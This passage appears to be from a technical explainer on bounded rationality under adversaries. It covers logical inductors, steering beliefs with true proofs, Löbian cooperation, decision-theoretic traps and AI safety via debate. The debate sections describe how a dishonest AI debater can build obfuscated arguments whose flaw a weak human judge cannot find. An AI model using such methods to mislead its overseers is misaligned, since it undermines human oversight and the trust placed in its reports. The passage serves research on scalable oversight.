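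The criterion also leaves out bettors who have private information or more computing power than its traders. The employee from the previous section could pick two large primes at random every day, publish their product and bet on the last digit of the smaller prime. His bets depend on private random choices, so the criterion doesn't cover his strategy. If the reasoner can't factor the products before it has to trade, the criterion doesn't prevent him from winning day after day.

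Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to think about. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch, one of the algorithm's inventors, and David Krueger note that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do and gives no usable estimate of the computation it needs. The theory does establish that a program can avoid unlimited losses to any efficient trader without being logically omniscient.

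### Steering a belief with true proofs

An adversary can also mislead an agent by choosing which proofs it sees. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to A, the statement that an employee's program will at some point open the payroll drive to outsiders. It also gives 1/2 to B, an unrelated statement of arithmetic, and treats the two as independent, so each of the four combinations of true and false has a probability of 1/4.

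The employee shows the agent that "A implies B" is a theorem. This excludes the case where A is true and B is false. Three equally likely cases remain, and A is true in only one, so its probability falls to 1/3. He then shows that A implies C, another statement to which the agent gave an independent probability of 1/2. The odds on A halve again, from 1:2 to 1:4, which is a probability of 1/5. After six such theorems the probability is 1/65, or about 1.5%, and a company with a 2% threshold would allow the program.

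He can find suitable theorems whether or not A is true. Anything implies a true statement, so if B is a theorem, "A implies B" is one too. He tells the agent about the implication but not that B is a theorem. Once the agent learns that B and C are theorems, the implications carry no further information and the probability of A returns to 1/2.

The employee can also push the probability up with theorems of the form "not A implies D". Each one removes half the cases where A is false and so doubles the odds of A. Starting from 1/5, three of them raise the probability to 1/3, then 1/2, then 2/3. Whoever chooses the order of the proofs can therefore move the belief up or down as often as he likes without telling the agent anything false.

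Abram Demski proves in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that this works on a large class of agents. The agent's probabilities must be computable, respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and give no theorem probability zero. The agent must also update by ordinary conditioning, which means discarding the cases that a new theorem excludes and rescaling the rest. For any statement A that such an agent is unsure about, there is another theorem that at least halves its odds on A. Demski credits this version of the result mainly to Scott Garrabrant.

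The proof has to show that the employee never runs out of theorems that the agent doubts. If, given A, the agent gave every theorem more than 50% and every refutable statement 50% or less, a program could separate theorems from refutable statements by computing the agent's probabilities. Logicians have proved that no program can do this. So the agent either gives some theorem 50% or less, or gives some refutable statement more than 50%. In the second case, the negation of that statement is a theorem that the agent gives less than 50%, so the employee has the theorem he needs in both cases.

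If A is decidable, a proof or refutation will eventually settle the agent's belief, but until then the belief can be arbitrarily wrong. If A is undecidable, the belief can swing back and forth forever. Demski worried less about hostile outsiders than about an agent misleading itself, since its own proof search could happen to produce theorems in a misleading order.

One might hope that an agent with enough computing power could learn to predict the employee's theorems, because a theorem that the agent already expects hardly changes its beliefs. Demski argues in *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* that this fails even against an adversary who simply works through all the theorems of arithmetic in a fixed order. Call them B₁, B₂ and so on. After the adversary has shown that A implies each of the first n, the odds on A are

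original odds × P(B₁, ..., Bₙ are all true, given A).

In the example with independent statements, the second factor is 2⁻ⁿ. To keep the odds from falling to zero, the agent would have to give a positive probability to all the theorems of arithmetic being true together. Somebody could then use its probabilities to randomly generate, with some chance of success, a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which no program can do, even with coin tosses. The agent can still protect itself by proving the theorems before the adversary presents them, as long as it doesn't choose what to prove by guessing what he will present, since that would still let him steer it.

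The agent's mistake is to ignore how the employee selected the theorems. Demski reports a comparison with a pit of coloured balls. If someone picks balls at random to show you, mostly blue ones suggest that the pit is mostly blue, but they suggest this much less strongly if he has been looking for blue ones. An agent that suspected the employee of collecting theorems against A could discount them in the same way, though Demski had no good model of this at the time. In his main version of the theorem, the agent updates on the fact that a statement is provable. In a later post, *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he also doubted whether one of the assumptions behind that version was a good model of bounded rationality.

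An adversary cannot steer a logical inductor's prices forever, since a trader could profit from every swing. Logical inductors avoid endless steering by not updating through ordinary conditioning. Their prices converge for any computable order of proofs, but an adversary may still be able to cause a great many swings first.

### A prior that limits the steering

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's way to block endless steering while keeping a form of conditioning. Eisenstat's agent imagines that nature announces true sentences one at a time. Nature draws each sentence at random from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence some positive weight, and redraws if the sentence contradicts earlier announcements under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The agent's probability for A is the chance that nature will eventually announce A. When somebody proves a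 theorem, the agent updates on nature having announced that theorem next, so it accounts in a simple way for where its information comes from.

To see what this changes, suppose somebody has just proved "A implies B" and that only A, B and their negations still matter. Assume that each of the four is equally likely to come next. If A comes next, A is true. If "not A" or "not B" comes next, A is false. If B comes next, the question stays open, and A and "not A" are then equally likely. The probability of A is therefore

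1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8,

a smaller fall than the one to 1/3 under ordinary conditioning. If B and "not B" were each a hundred times less likely to come up than A and "not A", the probability would fall only to 49.8%, because nature would almost certainly settle A before it said anything about B.

The weights of all sentences add up to 1, so only a limited number of sentences can be likely to come up before A or "not A". Once the adversary has used those, further implications have almost no effect. While A is unsettled, its probability can't fall below the weight of A, because A might be announced next. Similarly, it can't rise above 1 minus the weight of "not A", because "not A" might be announced next. The probability also converges to a limit that depends only on which sentences are eventually proved, not on their order.

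The protection is weak for most sentences. Readers of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn version of the result, pointed out that an adversary can still move a belief between its two limits. Fewer than fifty sentences can have a weight above 2%, and the employee can't push belief in those below the company's threshold. But a sentence about one particular program is unlikely to be among them, and its lower limit may be close to zero.

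Eisenstat's agent also never learns that someone is choosing its theorems. After a hundred implications against A, it still expects the next announcement to come from the original distribution. To check whether an announcement contradicts the earlier ones, it has to solve a SAT problem. The company's original requests were SAT problems too, so a reasoner that could always solve these quickly would not have needed probabilities for them.

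### Bounded inductive rationality

An adversary can also make an option's value depend on what the agent chooses. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) discuss an example they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent can take 50 cents or a closed box. The box contains $1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, takes the 50 cents, and is empty if the program takes the box.

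A logically omniscient agent that chooses deterministically would know what the box contains. If it knew the box held $1, it would take the box, but then the box would be empty. If it knew the box was empty, it would take the 50 cents, but then the box would hold $1. So no such agent can always choose the option it knows is better. This contradiction has the same source as the one about the program that ran its own checker, except that here the agent is trying to predict itself.

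Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the contradiction by judging an agent over a long series of decisions, using only the rewards that it actually receives. In each round the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, for example all those that a program can compute within some time limit. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

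- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good evidence against it. The agent has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total of rewards minus promises in those tests must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

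Suppose the agent faces the adversarial offer repeatedly. One hypothesis always recommends the 50 cents and predicts a reward of 0.5. This prediction is correct in every test, so the agent can never collect evidence against the hypothesis, and its own estimates can fall below 0.5 only finitely often. Those estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, so it must also earn at least 0.5 on average. The box pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent has to take the 50 cents in nearly every round. Another hypothesis may keep predicting $1 from the box. The agent has to test it occasionally, but each test is evidence against it, and the tests become increasingly rare.

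The same argument shows more generally that if an efficient program can identify an option in each round that pays at least some known amount, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least the average of those amounts. So nobody can keep taking money from an agent that could easily have refused to play. A similar result applies to options whose rewards look random to the agent. If the agent can choose between a sure payment and a payment equal to a distant binary digit of pi, and it can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to value the digit at 0.5.

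Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets an allowance that shrinks towards zero over the rounds but adds up to an unlimited total, so even a hypothesis with a terrible record can eventually afford another test.

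In one of their examples, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis always promises $1 from the box. Its allowances total about 14.4 over a million rounds. Once a hypothesis that promises 0.5 can afford its full bid, the first hypothesis must pay at least 0.5 for each win and gets nothing back. It can therefore win at most 28 more times in those million rounds, so its false promises do little damage.

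The same small allowances can make the agent extremely slow to find a better hypothesis. Suppose the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.5 and the tenth could earn 0.6. The tenth can't win an auction until its account exceeds 0.5, which takes more than 10²¹ rounds. If the allowance instead falls with the square root of n, this takes about 660 rounds, but the hypothesis that recommends the box can then win almost 4,000 times in a million rounds. Both schedules satisfy the theory because it has no deadline for good behavior.

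A more common standard for learning agents is to minimise regret, the difference between what the best available option would have paid and what the agent earned. In the adversarial offer, an agent can't keep its regret low without choosing randomly, because the box holds $1 every time a predictable agent takes the 50 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues also object that low regret can mean low earnings. In another of their examples, the first option pays 0.25 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent chooses it, and the second always pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes the second earns only 0.25 with no regret.

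The guarantees apply only to one decision at a time. The agent tries to maximise its reward in the current round, so an adversary could offer it slightly more now for a choice that makes all later offers worse. The agent also needs more computation than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, as in the diagonal argument, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice and promise the maximum reward for a different option, and the agent would never test that promise. The agent built from the auction needs only slightly more time than the limit on its hypotheses, but an adversary with more computing power can know of better options that none of the agent's hypotheses would find.

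When two of these agents play a game against each other, each is guaranteed an average reward at least as high as the best it could secure with a fixed move against an opponent trying to minimize its reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, this guarantees only the reward for mutual defection. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents can also learn to cooperate nearly all the time, but the conditions the agents satisfy don't require them to.

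## Agents that search for proofs about each other

Two inductive agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly may or may not learn to cooperate. Programs that can read each other's source code can sometimes cooperate even when they play only once, by proving facts about each other's behaviour. Each program's input is then the other program, whose author may have made it hard to analyse.

In the game in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, so game theorists usually conclude that rational players will both defect.

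In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program before moving. He considered a program that cooperates only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each, and neither author could do better by submitting something else, because the remaining copy would defect against it. But if one author adds a comment to the code, both programs defect. Critch wanted programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written.

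### Two agents with opposite defaults

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines two agents that each search all texts of up to k characters for a proof about the opponent's move.

- The cautious agent defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. (Its name in the paper is DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".)
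- The trusting agent cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect against it. (Its name is CUPOD.)

When its search fails, each agent uses a default, as the permission checker does after a timeout. The default is restrictive for the cautious agent and permissive for the trusting one.

The limit k applies to the length of the proof, and the search can take far more than k steps. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10³⁴ texts of just 20 characters, and a machine that checked a billion a second would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to check them all. Critch and colleagues point out that their theorems don't depend on the order of the search, so a practical agent could try promising proofs first. In 2022 they left open whether existing proof software could run two cautious agents on an ordinary computer.

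Suppose the trusting agent meets a program that always defects. The proof that this program defects is easy but longer than 10 characters, so with k = 10 the trusting agent cooperates and gets 0. With k = 1 billion, it finds the proof and defects.

If the proof system is sound, the cautious agent never cooperates with a defector, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too. Similarly, the trusting agent never defects against a cooperator. The trusting agent therefore seems more likely than the cautious agent to cooperate with a copy of itself.

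### Löb's theorem with a length limit

A cautious agent cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. When it meets its copy, both cooperate if k, the maximum length of the proofs they search, is large enough. This is surprising because each agent's proof seems to depend on the other's, so neither search seems able to succeed. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics, around 95% expected both agents to defect.

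The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Take a proof system that can express arithmetic and a statement P. If the system can prove "if P has a proof in the system, then P is true", it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove that its own proofs of P are reliable only if it can prove P anyway.

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of the proofs, so Critch proved a version that does. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and suppose the system can prove, for every k,

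"if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true",

where f(k) grows faster than the number of digits in k. Then there is some threshold such that the system can prove p(k) for every k above it. (This is the form for proof systems in which confirming that a proof exists takes at most a constant factor more text than the proof itself.)

Let p(k) be the statement that two cautious agents with limit k cooperate. The condition holds with f(k) = k, because a proof of cooperation within k characters makes the agents cooperate. To see why they cooperate, let S be the sentence "if S has a proof of at most √k characters, then the agents cooperate". A sentence can refer to itself much as a program can construct its own text.

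1. Suppose S has a proof of at most √k characters. A somewhat longer text can then prove that S has such a proof. Combining this with S gives a proof that the agents cooperate, and for large k it fits within k characters.
2. The agents would find that proof and cooperate. So if S has a proof of at most √k characters, the agents cooperate. This is exactly what S claims, so S is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 are a proof of S. Apart from the number k, the proof is the same for all large k, so its length grows only with the number of digits in k. For large enough k, it has fewer than √k characters.
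4. S therefore has a proof of the required length, and by step 2 the agents cooperate.

The threshold could be high. If the formal argument took 100,000 characters, √k would reach that length only when k reached ten billion. Critch and colleagues list calculating the actual lengths as an open problem.

The same argument works for two trusting agents with "defect" in place of "cooperate". A proof that they will defect makes them defect, so for large k such a proof exists and they find it. When k is too small for either pair to find a useful proof, the agents take their default actions, so two cautious agents get 1 each and two trusting agents get 2 each. Raising k far enough reverses these payoffs, so a longer search makes the trusting agents worse off.

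Critch proves that two different agents with different limits on proof length will cooperate if each always cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. The limits must be large enough, and each agent must allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code. The agents can therefore be written in different programming languages, which would stop the program that compares texts from cooperating. Critch and colleagues also describe a probabilistic agent that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. If q = 90% and k is large enough, two copies of this agent both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

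Other pairings are harder to work out. Critch and colleagues conjecture that when a cautious agent meets a trusting agent with the same large limit, both searches fail, so the cautious agent gets 3 and the trusting one gets 0. They had not proved this as of 2022, partly because a proof would have to show that certain short proofs don't exist.

### Opponents that are hard to analyse

An author can hide a program's move behind a long calculation. Suppose the program scrambles a number a million times and defects if the result is even. The author tries a few starting numbers until one gives an even result. If the scrambling has no shortcut, a proof that the program defects has to follow every step. At 100 characters a step, the proof is 100 million characters long, although the program runs in a fraction of a second.

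Whether this benefits the author depends on the agent his program meets. The table gives his program's payoff, and "short proof" there means a proof of at most k characters.

| The program's move | Payoff against the trusting agent | Payoff against the cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, with a short proof | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates, without a short proof | 2 | 0 |
| Defects, with a short proof | 1 | 1 |
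| Defects, without a short proof | 3 | 1 |

The author does best against the trusting agent by defecting in a way that is hard to prove. Raising k is a poor defence, because the author can double the length of the required proof by doubling the number of scrambling steps, while doubling k squares the number of texts the agent has to search.

A program's author does best against the cautious agent by making the program cooperate in a way that is easy to prove. Critch and colleagues see this as a major advantage of the cautious agent, since it gives other authors a reason to write clear and cooperative programs. They suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first move from trusting policies to cautious ones. The disadvantage is that the cautious agent also defects against well-meaning programs with messy code. Its owner has little reason to fix this, because the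 agent gets 3 each time.

### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can also cause an agent that reasons about its own choices to choose badly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The search can succeed even though $10 is more than $5.

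However, in standard logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true because it doesn't take the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the $5, which makes both halves of P true. The system can prove this from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. An agent with enough time finds the proof and takes the $5, while an agent that gives up early takes the $10.

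Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, but the agent mistakenly uses "if I take the $10" as a guide to what would happen if it did. They admit they slightly rigged the example by making the $10 the default. An agent could instead act on the first proof it finds about what taking each bill leads to, but its choice would then depend on the order of its search, and spurious proofs can be short.

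An adversary can influence that order. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the same kind of argument can make an agent that acts on such proofs take any action, whether the agent finds the proof itself or someone else presents it. Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one, so the adversary could also trap an agent that would never have found the proof on its own.

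Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't solve the problem. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 gives the other choice probability zero, so the expected payoff given that choice is undefined. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that is almost certain to take the worse action and will take the better one only if cosmic rays disturb its hardware. Conditional on taking the better action, the agent infers that its hardware is damaged and that it should pay a large sum to be reset, which makes the better action look worse.

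*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes a remedy in which the agent defies any proof of what it will do. Before comparing the bills, the agent looks for a proof that it will take a particular one, and if it finds such a proof, it takes the other. Taking the $10 does give the agent $10, so a proof of P leads in a few more lines to a proof that the agent won't take the $10. The agent would then take the $10, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system can't do that, so it has no proof of P within the agent's limit, and the agent takes the $10.

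For this to work, the first search has to allow slightly longer proofs than the second, to leave room for those few extra lines. The rule also relies on the proof checker being correct, because someone who gets a false proof past a faulty checker can make the agent take the $5 by "proving" that it will take the $10.

The rule has a more serious weakness when the agent deals with others. Suppose the agent searches all proofs of up to a million characters and, if it finds a proof of its own move, does the opposite. If the system is sound, no proof that short can show that the agent will cooperate. A cautious agent cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, so if it uses the same system with a limit of a million characters or less, it defects against this agent. The rule protects the agent from spurious proofs by making it unpredictable, which is also why the cautious agent defects.

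### An agent that simulates its predictor

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both gives the agent $1,000 more. But if the predictor is reliable, agents that take only the closed box get $1 million, while agents that take both get $1,000.

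Gary Drescher proposed a variant, "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor, say a billion steps to the predictor's million. The predictor can't run the agent's whole computation, but it can read the agent's code and reason about it. The agent simulates the predictor to find out whether the closed box is full, then takes both boxes because that is worth $1,000 more either way. The predictor can easily tell from the code that the agent will take both, so it leaves the closed box empty.

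The agent that can simulate the predictor ends up with $1,000. An agent with only ten thousand steps can't run that simulation. If it reasons that the predictor will probably be right about it whatever it chooses, it takes only the closed box and gets $1 million.

Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program powerful enough to simulate the cautious agent might look at that agent's move and then choose the best reply. Defecting is the best reply to either move, so the cautious agent finds no proof that the program will cooperate. It defects too, and both get 1. The program would have got 2 if it had cooperated without simulating the agent first.

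Many decision theorists would still defend taking both boxes, or defecting, since the agent's choice can't change what the other side has already done. If the opponent cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating earns 2p and defecting earns 2p + 1. Soares and Fallenstein reply that p isn't fixed when the opponent's move depends on a prediction of what the agent will do. They add that the prediction needn't be perfect. If the opponent makes the same move as the agent 90% of the time, cooperating earns 1.8 on average and defecting earns 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the moves match more than 75% of the time.

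The powerful agent could keep its computing power if it settled on a policy before working out the prediction. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) takes this approach with a logical inductor. Choosing when to settle on the policy is difficult because the inductor's beliefs are chaotic at first, but if the agent waits too long, it will already know the facts it was supposed to ignore.

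Being predictable can also be dangerous. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher has the source code of an agent that trades on the stock market. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. Once the virus is out, paying is the better choice, so an agent that considers only the consequences of its action from that point on will pay. But the researcher releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. He therefore never threatens an agent that would refuse, or one whose code he can't analyse, even if it would have paid.

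### Games in which computation has a price

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, reduce a player's payoff according to the computation it uses, instead of giving it a fixed budget. One of their examples is a version of the prime-number game that they discussed with Seeman. The number is a random odd number, and a right answer earns only $2, while a wrong answer still loses $1,000 and passing still earns $1. Standard game theory doesn't count computation against the payoff, so the best choice under it is to work out the answer, however long the number is.

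A guess does better than passing only if it is right with probability above 1001/1002, or about 99.9%. In the formal version, the numbers lie between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹, and any computation long enough to test one costs $2, so a player that tests the number ends up with nothing. About 3% of the odd numbers in this range are prime, so always answering "not prime" would lose about $27 on average. The best policy is therefore to pass. An adversary who chose the number could not make a player that passes lose money, but he could keep it from earning more than $1 by choosing numbers that cost too much to test.

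When using computation lowers a player's payoff, a game may have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of programs such that neither player could gain by switching to another. Halpern and Pass show this with rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. They subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same move, and 2 for using one that randomises. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising before the subtraction and at least 1 better after it, so neither player randomises in an equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one could do better with a different move.

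Penalizing computation can also help both players. Suppose two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 50 times. They should defect in the last round, because nothing follows it. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. In experiments, however, people often cooperate. Halpern and Pass explain this by penalizing the use of memory. "Tit for tat" cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. With their payoffs, a player would gain 2 by defecting against it only in the last round, but would have to keep count of the rounds. If each round is worth 10% less than the one before, that gain is worth only about 0.01 at the start, so even a small penalty for the extra memory outweighs it.

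In the factoring game, introduced by Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, Alice picks a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) analyses a version in which the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1, and each player's payoff shrinks by a fixed proportion with every step that player computes. Without this discounting, Bob could compute for as long as he needed and would always win.

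Suppose Bob's payoff halves with every second he computes. He gets 1 if he gives up immediately. If he factors the number after one second, his payoff of 2 has shrunk to 1, so he in effect has a one-second time limit and should try only if he expects to finish sooner.

Suppose Alice loses a millionth of her payoff with each step. In the equilibrium that Fortnow and Santhanam describe, she writes down a random number of about 50,000 binary digits, and Bob immediately gives up on factoring it. Writing the number takes one step per digit, so it reduces her payoff by about 5%. She doesn't need to know the factors herself.

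Fortnow and Santhanam prove that this is an equilibrium, in the limit as the loss per step shrinks to zero, if factoring is hard on average. The result holds even if Bob is more patient than Alice or has a faster computer, as long as his advantage is no more than some fixed power. If factoring is easy on average and Bob's advantage is large enough, he wins in every equilibrium. Even when factoring is hard, Bob wins in another equilibrium, where Alice sends the number 2. But Alice moves first, so she can choose the equilibrium that suits her.

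Bob's best answer to Alice would be a table of every number she might send, with its factors. He could look up her number in about the time it takes to read it. The theorem excludes this by requiring him to keep one fixed program while the loss per step shrinks and Alice's numbers get longer. If he could use a larger program each time, he would always win, but for numbers of 50,000 digits his table would need about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries.

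## Arguments chosen by a stronger reasoner

In the factoring game, Bob gives up on a number with 50,000 binary digits because he can't find its factors. If somebody told him the factors, he could check them by multiplying. Checking an answer is often much less work than finding it, so a reasoner with little computation can learn a lot from one with more. But the stronger reasoner chooses which arguments to present, and may choose one with a flaw that the weaker reasoner can't find.

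### Interactive proofs

A weak reasoner can sometimes test a claim even when nobody can give it a short written proof. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a weak verifier. The verifier must accept true claims and, whatever the prover does, reject false ones with high probability.

Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. Her friend can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

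In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that a weak verifier can test the answer to any question that a computer can settle using memory no greater than some fixed power of the question's length. This holds even if settling the question takes exponential time. One such question is whether a formula has no satisfying assignment, which the permission checker has to establish before it allows a request.

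These methods need a precise mathematical description of the question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that they fail in general if the answer depends on a black box, which one can question but not look inside. Human judgement is such a black box. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that if a conclusion depends on many human judgements and a single wrong one could overturn it, the verifier has to check them all.

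### Debate before a weak judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person who couldn't have answered the question alone decides between them. In theory, this covers the same range of questions as Shamir's theorem, and it still works when the answer depends on human judgement.

Suppose Alice claims that a million-step computation, in which each step combines two earlier results, gives the answer "yes". She writes down the result of every step. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob points to it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the binary digits the judge has to read, which are 20 for the location of the step and one each for its result and its two inputs. They prove that for every question a debate can settle,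 the judge needs to read only a number of digits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

Debaters can also narrow a dispute in stages. A reviewer who says new software fails can trace the failure to one function, then to one library call, and finally to the version of the library on the company's machines, which the judge can look up.

All of this assumes that Bob can find the wrong step. In the original theory he always can, because both debaters have unlimited computation.

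### Obfuscated arguments

The employee's request is to move the payroll file if the folder's two reference numbers multiply to N. Alice and Bob argue about whether any such pair exists, and neither knows the factors of N. Bob runs a quick test which shows that N is not prime, so he knows a pair exists. Alice says there is none, arguing first that no factor lies below some number X and then that none lies above it. Bob knows her conclusion is false, but he would need to know something about the factors to say which step is wrong. Alice can then split each step into smaller ranges, which makes the error still harder to find.

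Barnes and Christiano (2020) use a similar example in *Debate update* with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. In what they call the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater can present an argument that both debaters know is flawed, but neither can find the flaw.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, and her conclusion follows only if all of them are true. Exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. Whichever step the judge asks about, Alice can honestly say that it is 99% likely to be true. But the probability that all 100 are true is zero. It would be about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) if errors in different steps were independent, and 99% if they always occurred together. Each step is 99% likely to be true in all three cases, so that figure doesn't show how the errors are related.

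Checking a few steps doesn't help much either. A judge who checks ten of the 100 steps at random has only a 10% chance of finding the flaw. If he initially thought the argument equally likely to have one flaw or none, finding ten steps correct would raise his confidence in it from 50% to about 53%. Finding 50 correct would raise it only to 67%.

A sound argument of the same length would look the same to him. Every step he checked would be correct, and a dishonest opponent could complain, as Bob does, that the argument has a flaw he himself can't find.

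Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that seems 50% likely and argues for two steps, "A" and "A implies F". The first step is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, because F is false. She then splits each step in a similar way, using new statements. After seven rounds she has 128 steps, exactly one of which is false, and each is more than 99% likely to be true. In an ordinary debate, she would pick subclaims that are probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong.

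Barnes and Christiano found how easily dishonest debaters can mislead a judge when they had people debate physics questions. They recruited judges online and, after getting many careless judgements, kept only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. At first, dishonest debaters used simple tricks, such as evading questions or changing what an ambiguous word meant. The researchers dealt with evasion by making debaters state explicit claims and argue about one at a time. To deal with ambiguity, they let a debater question an opponent's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement.

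Obfuscated arguments still worked under these rules. As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied, including problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. The only apparent way to find the flaw was to check every step. Honest arguments were long too. Two of them had about 30 steps each before they were half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to decide correctly on a single step.

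The researchers didn't report how often obfuscated arguments fooled the judges, and they hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can construct such arguments, but weaker evidence of how often the arguments would win.

Bob could object to the type of argument Alice uses. In the factoring example, he could explain that testing whether a number is prime is easy but finding its factors is hard, so his failure to find the flaw is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Barnes and Christiano accept this for factoring. For physics, they reply that an expert's suspicion may rest on having solved many similar problems, and the expert can't easily pass that experience on to a judge during a debate. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw, either because the argument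 is short or because it fails only when many of its steps are wrong.

### Short arguments

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, handles arguments short enough to write out. One debater, Alice, must present the whole argument in steps that a person could judge one by one. The other, Bob, predicts what a person would say about each step and points to one he thinks is wrong. The judge rules on that step alone. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to carry out the argument, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

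If a person could judge each of the 100 steps in Alice's argument, Bob would find the false one. "N has no factor below X" wouldn't count as a step, because nobody can judge it directly. Alice would have to show the divisions, and for a large N there are far too many to write out.

The method assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that the full argument is short enough for them to produce. Barnes and Christiano had already given a reason to doubt the second assumption. They thought experts can justifiably be 90% sure of many more answers than they could support with an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

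Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judgements on which people differ. Alice states what share of people would agree with a step, and if Bob disputes her figure, the judge asks a sample of people. Small errors in these shares can add up over a long argument, so the sample has to be larger if the conclusion is sensitive to them. The sample's size doesn't depend on the argument's length, so it counts as constant in the theory. But with the numbers in the paper's protocol, it is about 20 million answers even when the conclusion's probability can shift by no more than the shares do. Such numbers are usually much larger than necessary, but the result shows only how the effort grows, not that the method is practical.

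### Arguments that survive some errors

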